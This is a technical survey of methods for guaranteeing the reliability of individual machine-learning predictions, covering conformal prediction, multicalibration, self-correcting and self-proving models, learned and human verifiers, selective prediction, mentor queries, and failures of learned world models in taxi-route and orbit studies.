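A developer who names a finite number of non-overlapping classes can get 90% coverage in each by running split conformal prediction separately on each class. Each class needs at least nine calibration examples of its own, so a class with a frequency of 0.001% requires a random sample of about 900,000. The 90% is still an average within each class.

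Most people belong to several classes at once, defined by age, sex and medical history. Gibbs and colleagues handle such overlaps by treating a class as a way of weighting inputs. Let C be 1 if the prediction set contains the truth and 0 otherwise. Coverage is exactly 1 − α at every input if and only if

average of f(x) · (C − (1 − α)) = 0

for every function f. If f is 1 everywhere, the equation expresses marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a class and 0 outside, it expresses coverage within that class. Requiring the equation for every f is impossible, so Gibbs and colleagues require it for a chosen collection of functions. Their method fits a threshold that depends on the classes to which the input belongs, and refits it for each new input.

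With G classes, one version of the method guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in a class of frequency p, and at most

1 − α + G/((n + 1)p).

The upper limit matters because excess coverage comes from sets that are larger than necessary. With 50 classes and 10,000 calibration examples, the limit for a class of frequency 1% is above 100%, so it has no effect. With a million examples, the excess is at most half a percentage point. A second version uses randomisation to make the coverage exact. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to shifts that change the correct answers as well as the inputs, if the developer can specify the possible shifts.

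Developers often can't specify functions that describe how their data will shift. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested the method of Gibbs and colleagues on corrupted photographs and on pictures from wildlife cameras. The researchers found it hard to define such functions for these shifts, so they used a generic collection of bell-shaped ones. Exact coverage is impossible for such a large collection, but the method can estimate the coverage it achieves under each shift.

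When the classes are known, covering each one can require only modestly wider ranges. In the Alzheimer's study, treating subgroups separately widened the ranges only for the subgroup with heavy-tailed errors. Ranges for people without the APOE4 gene variant, which raises the risk of the disease, kept their original width at 95% coverage. A single width large enough for carriers of the variant would have made everyone's range 1.2 times as wide. On clinical subgroups, the study's method also produced ranges up to 35% narrower than those from the method of Gibbs and colleagues, with about the same coverage.

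### Weighted conformal prediction under a known shift

If a developer knows the density ratio w(x), *weighted conformal prediction* restores marginal coverage for deployment queries. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) credits this extension to Tibshirani and colleagues in 2019. The method weights each calibration score by the value of w at its input. It also includes the new input's weight, assigned to an infinitely high score because the true score is unknown. The threshold is the lowest score at which the cumulative weight reaches 90% of the total. In the framework of Gibbs and colleagues, this corresponds to a collection with a single function, w.

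If the nine calibration patients and the new patient all have a weight of 1, the nine scores have exactly 90% of the total weight, and the threshold is the largest of them, as before. If the new patient instead has a weight of 3, the nine scores have only 9/12, or 75%, of the total weight, and her range must include every number. For a bounded 90% range, the calibration weights must add up to at least 9 · w(x). Because the weights average 1, this takes about 9 · w(x) calibration examples.

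If deployment shifts to a single query x, the ratio w(x) is 1/π(x), where π(x) is the query's training frequency. If that frequency is one in ten billion, weighting needs about 90 billion calibration examples. The impossibility theorem therefore still applies to weighting, even when the developer knows the ratio exactly.

### Multicalibration and its cost in data

A predictor that reports probabilities can aim for a similar guarantee without prediction sets. Calibration means that the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. It is a weak guarantee by itself, because a predictor that always reports the event's overall frequency is calibrated. *Multicalibration* requires calibration within each of many groups of inputs.

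The error in a class is a weighted sum over the probabilities v that the predictor outputs there. Each term is the gap between v and the actual frequency of the event among the queries in the class that receive v, multiplied by those queries' share of all queries. The multicalibration error η is the largest such sum over the classes. Because the weights are shares of all queries, the average gap inside a class that makes up a fraction p of queries can be as large as η/p. With η = 0.01 and a class that makes up 1% of queries, this bound is 1, which every predictor satisfies.

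*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, apart from logarithmic factors, about

η^(−3)

examples are necessary and sufficient when the number of classes may grow as η shrinks. Ordinary calibration needs about η^(−2). For η = 0.01, this is a million examples instead of 10,000. The bound for the original algorithm, from 2018, was η^(−7), or 10^14 examples. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) proves a higher lower bound, η^(−(k+2)), for more complicated summaries of an outcome's distribution, where k is the number of levels in the summary.

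If the number of classes is fixed at G, the number of samples needed falls back to η^(−2), multiplied by up to 2^G. The developer groups queries that belong to exactly the same classes into a cell and estimates the average outcome in each of the at most 2^G cells. With 20 classes, there can be about a million cells.

Multicalibration is still a guarantee about averages. Suppose a cell contains equal numbers of queries with true risks of 0.1% and 19.9%. A predictor that predicts 10% for all of them is perfectly calibrated in every named class but wrong on every query.

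### Limiting how much coverage varies

Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, propose a guarantee that doesn't require named classes. Let m(x) be the miss rate at input x. Marginal coverage limits the mean of m(x), and conditional coverage limits its maximum. Between the two lies a bound on the L^k norm,

(mean of m(x)^k)^(1/k) ≤ α.

Larger values of k give more weight to inputs with poor coverage. By Markov's inequality for the k-th power of the miss rate, the share of inputs with a miss rate of t or more is at most (α/t)^k. For α = 0.1, the share with less than 80% coverage is at most 50% when k = 1, 25% when k = 2 and 12.5% when k = 3.

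However, estimating m(x)² requires two outcomes for the same input, and data with continuous inputs contain only one. Lee and Ren therefore bound the miss rate in neighbourhoods. Their method draws neighbourhoods at random, assigns two calibration examples to each, and keeps the pairs in which both examples fall inside. Since the examples are independent, the chance of missing both is the square of the neighbourhood's miss rate. The method lowers the threshold as far as it can while keeping the share of double misses, plus a small correction, at or below α², which is 1% for α = 0.1. The general version replaces the sharp boundaries with smooth weights.

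This gives at least 80% coverage in at least three quarters of the neighbourhoods, but the user doesn't know which neighbourhoods may fall short. In high dimensions, few pairs of examples land in the same small neighbourhood. With too few such pairs, the correction alone exceeds 1% and the method has to output every answer.

### Filtering what a language model claims

A language model can word a correct reply in countless ways, so a set of all acceptable replies would be of little use. Researchers have instead applied conformal prediction to the claims within a reply. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a method, published by Mohri and Hashimoto in 2024, that splits a reply into claims, estimates how likely each is to be true, and deletes those below a threshold. Annotators check the claims in each calibration reply, and the reply's score is the lowest threshold at which every remaining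 claim is true. Setting the threshold to the 90% quantile of these scores leaves no false claims in the output for 90% of prompts on average.

Suppose a reply about a drug contains five claims with estimates of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and only the third is false. The threshold must be above 0.8 to remove it, so the filter also deletes two true claims. Better estimates would let the filter keep more true claims. A filter can always meet the guarantee by deleting everything, because an empty reply contains no false claims. Similarly, a blood-pressure range that includes every number always contains the true value.

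Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, address both the uneven coverage and the loss of accurate claims. They adapt the function-based method so that the threshold can depend on the prompt, and they improve the scoring function by training it through the calibration procedure. With a prompt-dependent threshold, the filter removes accurate claims mainly on difficult topics. If the model's estimates are unreliable for rare diseases, a filter with 90% coverage on rare diseases must delete more of the model's claims about them.

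Two papers continue this work. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) aims for coverage within groups of prompt–claim pairs, because exact coverage for each document is impossible without assumptions. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) replaces the single threshold with one that varies with the input's features. In its tests on language and vision-language models, this made results more reliable within subgroups and often improved the trade-off between coverage and set size.

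A system can also decline to answer whenever its confidence is below a threshold. According to *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), setting a separate threshold for each group does not protect all groups at once. If each of 20 groups independently has a 5% chance of exceeding its permitted error rate because of unlucky calibration data, the chance that at least one does is 64%. The Bonferroni correction limits that overall chance to 5% by limiting each group's chance to 0.25%. With 1,000 calibration examples per group, Vovk's bound then requires a safety margin of 5.5 percentage points instead of 3.9, so the system declines more often.

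## Can a single answer be checked or corrected at the time it is given?

Conformal methods set their thresholds before a query arrives, and they guarantee coverage on average over inputs. Once a query arrives, a system can also recompute the answer from other answers, supply a proof that a separate program checks, or leave the question to someone else.

### Correcting an answer with random queries

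Suppose a program should multiply a number by 7 and keep the last two digits of the result. It does this correctly for 99 of the inputs from 0 to 99 but gives a wrong answer for 36. A user who needs the answer for x = 36 can draw a random r between 0 and 99 and compute

Q(x + r) − Q(r),

where sums and differences also wrap around at 100. If r = 41, the program returns 39 for 77 and 87 for 41. The difference is −48, which wraps around to 52. This is the correct answer, since 7 × 36 = 252. The method fails only for r = 0 and r = 36, the two values that make it query the faulty input, so its error probability is 2%.

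*Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024) credits this construction to Richard Lipton. It works for any linear function, one where f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). If r is uniformly random, so is x + r for any x. If a program is wrong on 1% of inputs, the calls on x + r and r therefore each fail with probability at most 1%, and by the union bound the corrected answer is wrong with probability at most 2%. This bound holds for every x because the probability is over r, not the query. A majority vote over five runs with fresh random numbers lowers the bound to 0.008%, and 15 runs lower it to about one in seven billion.

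Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld extended the idea to every *random self-reducible* function, one whose value at any input can be computed from its values at random inputs. According to *Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024), their self-correctors turn a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability, without looking inside it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) gives the example of a program P that adds and subtracts but is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user draws a random u and computes

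P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

The majority answer over many runs is almost certainly right, and finding it doesn't require knowing where the errors are. But in every run the outer call adds two numbers that total x + y, so this version relies on the errors being scattered. Repetition would not help if the program failed on every pair with that total.

Correction is easier if the program returns "no answer" instead of a wrong one. For a linear function, the majority vote tolerates wrong answers on just under 25% of inputs. If the program gives no answer on 40% of inputs and is right on the rest, at least one r in five gives two usable answers, and the user can keep drawing new values of r until that happens. *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems* (2026) studies linear problems in which the program may answer only a fraction ε of inputs.

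All these methods need a formula that recovers f(x) from the answers to other queries. Each of those queries, taken by itself, must also follow the distribution for which the error rate is known. Questions about the world rarely meet either condition. Adding a random number to every entry in a patient's record doesn't produce a meaningful record, and the disease risks of randomly chosen strangers don't determine the patient's own risk.

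Probability theory supplies some formulas for checking answers against each other, such as P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B). But if A is a reactor accident, both queries on the right also concern that accident and belong to the same rare class, so the predictor may get all three wrong in the same way. If the true probabilities are 0.01, 0.004 and 0.006, a predictor that answers 0.001, 0.0004 and 0.0006 understates each one tenfold and still satisfies the formula.

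Even some precisely defined problems probably lack the structure needed for self-correction. *A New View on Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems* (2013) describes a result by Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan about NP-complete problems, such as finding a solution to a set of logical constraints. The result implies that no self-corrector for these problems can choose all its random queries in advance, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. *Learning Randomized Reductions* presents a program that searches for correction formulas by sampling a function's values, fitting candidate formulas and formally verifying the results. The program can succeed only where such a formula exists.

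### A proof with each answer

A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, even if finding one is hard. The greatest common divisor of two numbers has a similar property. If a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6, it can add the numbers −1 and 3 as a proof. A short program then checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that

84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

If 84u + 30v = 6 for some integers u and v, any common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 6, so it can't be larger than 6. This check rejects every wrong answer. For example, 12 fails because it doesn't divide 30, and 3 fails because 84u + 30v is a multiple of 6 for all integers u and v.

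Amit and colleagues call a model that supplies such proofs *self-proving*. The proof can be a conversation in which the checking program, or *verifier*, sends the model questions and then accepts or rejects its answer. The verifier must be *sound*, meaning that for every query and every wrong answer, it accepts with probability at most s, even if the model has unlimited computing power and was designed with full knowledge of the verifier. The guarantee for the trained model is weaker because it holds only on average over queries. The model's *verifiability* β is the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a query drawn from the training distribution. The model therefore answers at least a fraction β − s of such queries correctly.

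Soundness doesn't depend on the query distribution. If deployment queries are harder than training queries, the verifier may reject more answers, but each wrong answer still passes with probability at most s. In the algebra student's case, the verifier would almost always reject a wrong answer of 42, however unusual his question is.

The guarantee limits the chance that a wrong answer passes, which differs from the chance that an accepted answer is wrong. If the model always gets a query wrong, every accepted answer to that query is wrong. With s = 1%, a user who keeps asking it until an answer passes will get a wrong answer after about 100 attempts. Running the verifier three times with fresh randomness, and accepting an answer only if all three runs pass it, reduces s to one in a million.

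Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. *Transcript Learning* trains the model to imitate recorded conversations in which the verifier accepted the proof, which someone has to produce. *Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback* lets the model generate its own answers and proofs and reinforces those that the verifier accepts. This requires no recordings, but the model must sometimes produce an accepted proof by chance before it can learn. The researchers trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove them correct, and with annotated transcripts it reached a verifiability of 96%. On the other 4% of inputs, the user has no verified answer and must try again or use another method.

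The greatest difficulty is specification, because somebody has to define the correct answer exactly, write a verifier for it and prove the verifier sound. In principle, interactive proofs exist for every yes/no problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. But "does this patient have the disease?" has no exact definition in terms of her record. A verifier for a predictor's probabilities would also need an exact definition of the target P.

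Software is one area where such definitions exist. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trains language models with tools that check a program against a written specification. Writing the annotations these tools need to guide the proof is the main practical bottleneck. The proof covers only what the specification requires. If a sorting program's specification requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The paper therefore adds an audit of the submitted program, and this audit can overrule the verifier. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) also reports progress on generating verified code but concludes that the gap between written specifications and verified code remains open.

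Interactive proofs can also certify a model's average score. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes how a model's owner can prove this score to an auditor. For a precision of one percentage point, the auditor has to evaluate on the order of 100 outputs instead of 10,000. The proof gives no guarantee for any single answer.

### Verifiers that make mistakes

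Developers can train a verifier when nobody can write a sound one. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) trains two networks together. The prover generates arguments for a particular answer, whether or not it is correct, and the verifier learns to decide which answer is right. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends this to longer conversations and several provers. It also proves that in the original kind of game, a stable outcome of training is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

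A learned verifier can also have a low average error and still fail on particular inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish two training objectives for a verifier of computer code. One minimises its average error, which can leave some incorrect programs that the verifier reliably accepts. The other minimises its worst error, but training can measure this only on the examples in the dataset. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) proves guarantees for learned verifiers that must reject any faulty chain of reasoning, but the problems are still drawn from a distribution. A verifier with this guarantee could therefore accept faulty reasoning on a rare class of problems.

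People also make mistakes when they check answers. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses a person who questions a language model about one claim over several rounds. The person rejects the claim as soon as a check fails and accepts it after enough checks have passed. Each application must supply upper limits on how often a check lets a false claim pass and how often the person carries out a check incorrectly. If both limits hold in every round, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the probability of ever accepting a false claim stays below a chosen level for each claim, not only on average.

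Freivalds' test checks whether a matrix C is the product of A and B. The verifier draws a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C is wrong, some row of AB − C has a non-zero entry. Flipping the matching entry of r changes the difference between A(Br) and Cr in that row, so the two can match for at most half of all lists r. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product by the standard method.

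Suppose a person carries out each test and makes a mistake 2% of the time. A false claim then passes one test with probability at most 52%, and a true claim passes with probability at least 98%.

| Tests required | False claim accepted, at most | True claim accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 98% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 90% |
| 10 | 0.14% | 82% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 67% |

More tests give better protection against false claims but cause more true ones to fail. Tiredness would raise the 2% over a long review.

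Most claims have no equivalent of Freivalds' test. Zhang and colleagues also discuss a conference schedule that must satisfy J requirements, where checking one at random finds any conflict with probability at least 1/J. With 20 requirements and one conflict, it takes 59 random checks for a 95% chance of finding the conflict, so the organiser would do better to check all 20. They also ran simulations on two sets of difficult exam questions, with a second language model in place of the person. Answers that the second model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

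### Declining to answer

In *selective prediction*, the system computes a confidence score for each query and answers only if the score exceeds a threshold. This requires neither a formula nor a proof. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 method by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv that bounds the error rate among the answered queries. The bound holds with high probability for new queries from the same distribution as the labelled data. The drawback is that some queries go unanswered.

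This error rate is again an average. Suppose it is at most 0.1%, the system answers half of all queries, and a rare class makes up 0.001% of queries. Answering every query in that class incorrectly adds only 0.002 percentage points to the error rate.

A good confidence score would make the system decline those queries. But the score usually comes from a network trained on an average, so it can have the same problem. Suppose a network that predicts whether an answer is right has an average excess loss of 0.0001 nats. If it gives 99.9% confidence to an answer that is certainly wrong, its excess loss on that query is 6.9 nats. By Markov's inequality, it can do this on up to 0.0014% of queries, which is enough to cover the whole rare class. The predictor and the score may well fail on the same queries, since both were trained on data with few examples of the class. Yoon and colleagues observed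 such misplaced confidence in their negation tests.

Recognising an unfamiliar query may be easier than answering it. A network that has never seen a particular disease might still detect that a scan looks unusual. A score that measures how unfamiliar a query is can greatly reduce the average error in practice, but the developer can test whether it works on a given class only with queries from that class. A guarantee for untested classes has to use information other than the average error.

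Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, use the deployment queries themselves. In their setting, a system receives a whole batch of queries before it answers any of them, and an adversary may have chosen every one. The researchers assume that the correct answers follow a fixed yes/no rule from a known set H. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Train a rule h from H that fits all the labelled training examples.
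2. Search H for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a chosen share of the queries still accepted, counted as a fraction of the whole batch.
3. Reject every query on which the two rules disagree, and repeat the search until it finds no such rule.

The correct rule is in H and agrees with h on the training data. So if h were wrong on more than the chosen share of the batch, the search would find the correct rule, or another that disagrees with h at least as much, and the algorithm would continue. The algorithm also never rejects a training example, so it rejects few new queries of the same kind.

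For n training examples, a batch of n queries and a set H with VC dimension d, both the share of the batch answered wrongly and the share of ordinary queries rejected are, with high probability, at most about

√(2d log₂(2n)/n).

With d = 10 and n = 1,000,000, the limit is 2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve much on the square root in general, so halving the limit takes about four times as much data.

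Access to the batch matters because an adversary can find one query that a system answers wrongly with high confidence and submit it repeatedly. An ordinary selective predictor chooses which queries to answer without looking at the batch, so it can get every submission wrong. Rejectron would detect that a suspiciously large part of the batch depends on an answer that the training data do not determine. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such a guarantee requires some access to unlabelled test queries.

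The guarantee covers every possible deployment distribution, but it limits only the share of the batch that is answered wrongly. In a batch of a million, a 2% limit allows 20,000 wrong answers, and a query that appears once can be one of them. The share is calculated over the whole batch, including rejected queries, so if the algorithm rejects 90% of the batch, up to 20% of the answers it gives can be wrong. The rejection rate has no useful limit when deployment queries are entirely new. For queries with a density ratio of at most W, the share rejected is at most W times the rejection rate in training.

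The guarantee also depends on the correct answers being nearly deterministic. If even the best rule in H is wrong on 1% of training and deployment queries, errors and rejections together can be on the order of 10%, whatever the algorithm. For questions with uncertain outcomes, where the best yes/no rule is often wrong, the guarantee is vacuous.

### Asking a mentor

When a system declines to answer, someone else may have to decide. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that faces a series of situations and in each can either act or ask a mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding a catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the chance that no catastrophe ever happens. The system never observes the probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does. The goal is for the total extra risk, compared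 with letting the mentor decide every time, to approach zero as the number of situations T grows. The share of situations in which the system asks should also approach zero.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that a system cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks its mentor for help. They divide the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking about one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose there are about 31,600 sections and a million situations, and the system asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in almost all situations and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess has, on average, only about a one in 126,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but after about half a million wrong guesses the chance of having avoided one is around 2%. The mentor would certainly have avoided catastrophe. As the number of situations grows,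 any system that asks in a vanishing share of them is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

Two further assumptions make the goal achievable. The first, *local generalisation*, is that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, then ignoring a similar 3.1 mm spot is probably also safe. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set that is simple enough to learn, such as one with a finite VC dimension, provided the situations aren't too concentrated in small regions.

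The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor at random times to limit the number of mistakes. To limit the damage from each mistake, it also queries the mentor whenever the current situation is too far from every recorded one in which the mentor took the proposed action.

The resulting limit applies to the total extra risk over all situations, whereas Christiano's regret bound for low-stakes decisions allows total regret to grow. If the mentor always chooses the best action, no single situation can add more than this total to the expected risk. But if n numbers describe each situation, the limit shrinks only as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of situations in which the learner asks a question shrinks only as T^(−1/(4n+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors.

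| Numbers per situation | Increase in T that halves the risk limit | Increase in T that halves the share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 times | 64 times |
| 3 | 128 times | 16,000 times |
| 10 | 2 million times | 4 trillion times |

High dimensions weaken this guarantee for much the same reason as they weaken the cone bound. Few situations are close to any that the mentor has already handled, so the system has to keep asking. The algorithm also requires a prohibitive amount of computation because it keeps a weight for every candidate. With T = 1,000,000, n = 1 and a VC dimension of 5, there can be about 10^28 candidates. Local generalisation is also hard to justify for text, where one added "not" can reverse the right action. Plaut and colleagues note that the algorithm only needs to measure distances under which the assumption holds, but to do so it must still recognise which situations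 are unfamiliar.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) use disagreement between models, instead of distance, to decide when to ask for help. Their system imitates a human demonstrator and keeps a Bayesian posterior over models of what the demonstrator would do. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns to it. These minimums can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the demonstrator to act. Suppose one of two leading models gives "approve" a probability of 2/3 and "refuse" 1/3, while the other gives the reverse. The system then approves, refuses or asks, each with probability 1/3.

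The system by Cohen and colleagues never takes an action with a higher probability than the demonstrator would, as long as the true model is among the leading ones. This holds for every input, including one unlike anything before it. A Bayesian mixture's limit on total error doesn't guarantee this, because the mixture can still make a confident error at any step. When a leading model first disagrees with the true one, Cohen and colleagues' system becomes more likely to ask the demonstrator. The probability of asking approaches zero over time.

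The system needs a demonstrator who is always available and enough computing power to maintain the posterior. The demonstrator's true policy must also be among the models the system starts with. If it isn't, the leading models can all predict the same action, one the demonstrator would never take, and the system will take it without querying the demonstrator.

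## Do accurate world models fail on particular queries?

A system that plans needs to predict what its actions will lead to, unlike one that copies a mentor. A *world model* is a learned predictor of what follows from a state or an action, such as a planet's position next week or a taxi's location after a left turn. A query describes a situation and often a proposed action, and the answer is what happens next. In simple worlds such as street maps, researchers know the true rules, so they can check individual answers as well as the average error.

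### Taxi routes with forced detours

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. Each route consists of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "southwest". The models received no map and learned only to predict the next direction. The researchers generated the training routes as shortest paths, as shortest paths after random changes to the street lengths, and as random walks.

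The models' top-ranked next turn was legal almost 100% of the time, and 96% to 99% of their complete routes were valid. The model trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. Vafa and colleagues then forced detours. At each step, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's turn with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes.

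| Training routes | No detours | 1% of steps | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The shortest-path routes average about 40 tokens, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, about two thirds of routes have no detour. A 66% success rate is roughly what we would expect if almost any detour ruined the route. Shortest paths contain no wrong turns, so the training data had no examples of recovering from one.

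To see what map the random-walk model's routes implied, the researchers sampled 6,400 of them and used a program to draw a map that fit them. The program kept the true intersections and added a false street only when it couldn't draw a route otherwise. The resulting map had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. When the researchers instead put random errors into correct routes at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors did not look like isolated mistakes.

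Vafa and colleagues prove that a model recovers the true rules if its next-step predictions are exactly right, but being nearly right does not guarantee this. For example, suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that always gives every column a probability of 1/7 has no information about the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

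### A faithful map and a lost position

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model and reached a different conclusion about its map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell with at least 90% accuracy from this activity whether the taxi was there. For 89% of legal moves, they could also identify the next intersection. They then edited the model's internal position to match another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections tested, the model usually made the correct move from the edited position, which is evidence that it uses the map.

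Beckmann and colleagues attribute the failures to the model losing track of the taxi's position. The model stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity. When the signal for the current intersection weakens, the pattern for another can dominate, and the model may output a turn that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of ordinary data but 5.4% of a test with distant destinations, a density ratio of 54.

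In Beckmann and colleagues' version of the detour test, the model succeeded on 63% of rides, and strengthening the correct position signal raised this to 72%. The two studies disagree about why the model fails, but in both it fails on more than a third of heavily disrupted rides despite almost perfect next-step accuracy. Beckmann and colleagues also found poor internal maps in models trained on the two kinds of shortest path. At most 17% of intersections met the 90% standard, and almost no detour rides succeeded.

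A larger model was not more reliable. A narrower random-walk model succeeded on 77.5% of detour rides. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) changes the training objective so that the model also predicts its own next internal state, and reports better planning and a more compact internal map. All the models it compared scored 100% on the next-turn test, so the test could not distinguish them. In Beckmann and colleagues' comparison, the new objective raised detour success only slightly, to 78.5%.

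### Orbits and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits has learned the mechanics behind them. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

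The researchers then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, giving it 1% of the true forces in our solar system. Its predictions of the other forces were poor. They repeated the test across thousands of systems, this time having the model predict only the strength of the force, and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including one in which the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one body's mass. When the predictions came from a simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law in all five samples.

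In a smaller test, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received a planet's positions and ten force values in a prompt, and most of their predictions for the remaining values were poor. The models weren't told that the values were forces, and the test covered only five solar systems.

The orbit study differs from the taxi study because the original training did not include predicting forces. A small average error in predicted positions does not limit the error in predicted forces, even though the same law determines both.

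Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to how the model receives positions. The original study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so the model had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates in a simplified version of the task and added noise during training to stabilize long forecasts. They then varied how many past positions the model could use.

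For the model given two past positions, a linear formula could recover the force from the model's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect). For the model given 100 past positions, a linear formula recovered the force less accurately (about 0.9) but the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost perfectly (0.998). The model with the longer history also made more accurate forecasts, so selecting models by average prediction error would favour the one that fits ellipses. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better on unfamiliar systems, but they did not test this.

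Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, kept the bins and added physical information to the training. When the model also had to predict angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, its mean squared position error over 128 steps fell from 0.86 to 0.14 square astronomical units, averaged over five training runs. However, a variant that predicts positions relative to the star had an error of 0.20 on ordinary test orbits and 1.63 on test orbits with an eccentricity of 0.75, although the second test was shorter. Given the training distribution, only about 1% of training orbits would have been at least that elongated. Adding another training objective reduced the error on the elongated test orbits to 0.76.

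### How a search selects errors

A planner uses a world model to compare actions and picks the one with the best predicted result. Suppose there are 1,000 actions, with true values ranging from 0 to 0.9. The model predicts 999 of these values exactly but predicts a value of 1 for an action that is worth 0. Its average error across the actions is only 0.001. But the planner always picks the overrated action, so the error on its choice is 1 and it loses 0.9 compared with the best action.

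Searching more actions increases the risk. If 0.1% of all possible actions are overrated in this way and the planner examines 100 at random, the chance that it picks an overrated one is 9.5%. With 1,000 actions the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%.

Mild errors also affect the choice. Suppose all 1,000 actions are worth 0.5, and the errors in their predicted values are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest prediction will average about 0.82. The planner loses nothing because all the actions are equally good, but its forecast for the chosen action is far too high. Heavy-tailed errors can make the overestimate much larger.

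*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) reports this effect in published world models that predict compressed internal states. The researchers used search methods that sample many plans and shift later samples towards those with the lowest predicted cost. They carried out the current plan after every round of the search, not just the last. With one standard method on two tasks, the predicted cost kept falling while the true cost stopped falling or rose. Limiting the size of the actions removed only some of the bad plans.

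### When is the average error small enough?

The *regret* of a choice is the true value of the best action minus that of the chosen one. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves that if a planner chooses the action with the highest predicted value, and the error on every candidate is at most e, the regret is at most 2e. For example, suppose e is 0.05 and the highest prediction is 0.8. The chosen action is worth at least 0.75. The best action's prediction is at most 0.8, so it is worth at most 0.85, and the regret is at most 0.1. If the best action is worth over 2e more than every other action, the planner must choose it.

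This guarantee requires a limit on every candidate's error. An average error ε provides one only if every candidate has some weight in the average. If each has a weight of at least p, the errors on the best and chosen actions together can be at most ε/p, so

regret ≤ ε/p.

With 1,000 equally weighted actions, ε = 0.001 gives a regret bound of 1, which rules nothing out when all values lie between 0 and 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.01, ε must be at most 0.00001. Plans of ten steps with ten options at each step give ten billion candidates, and the same guarantee then requires ε to be at most 10^−12.

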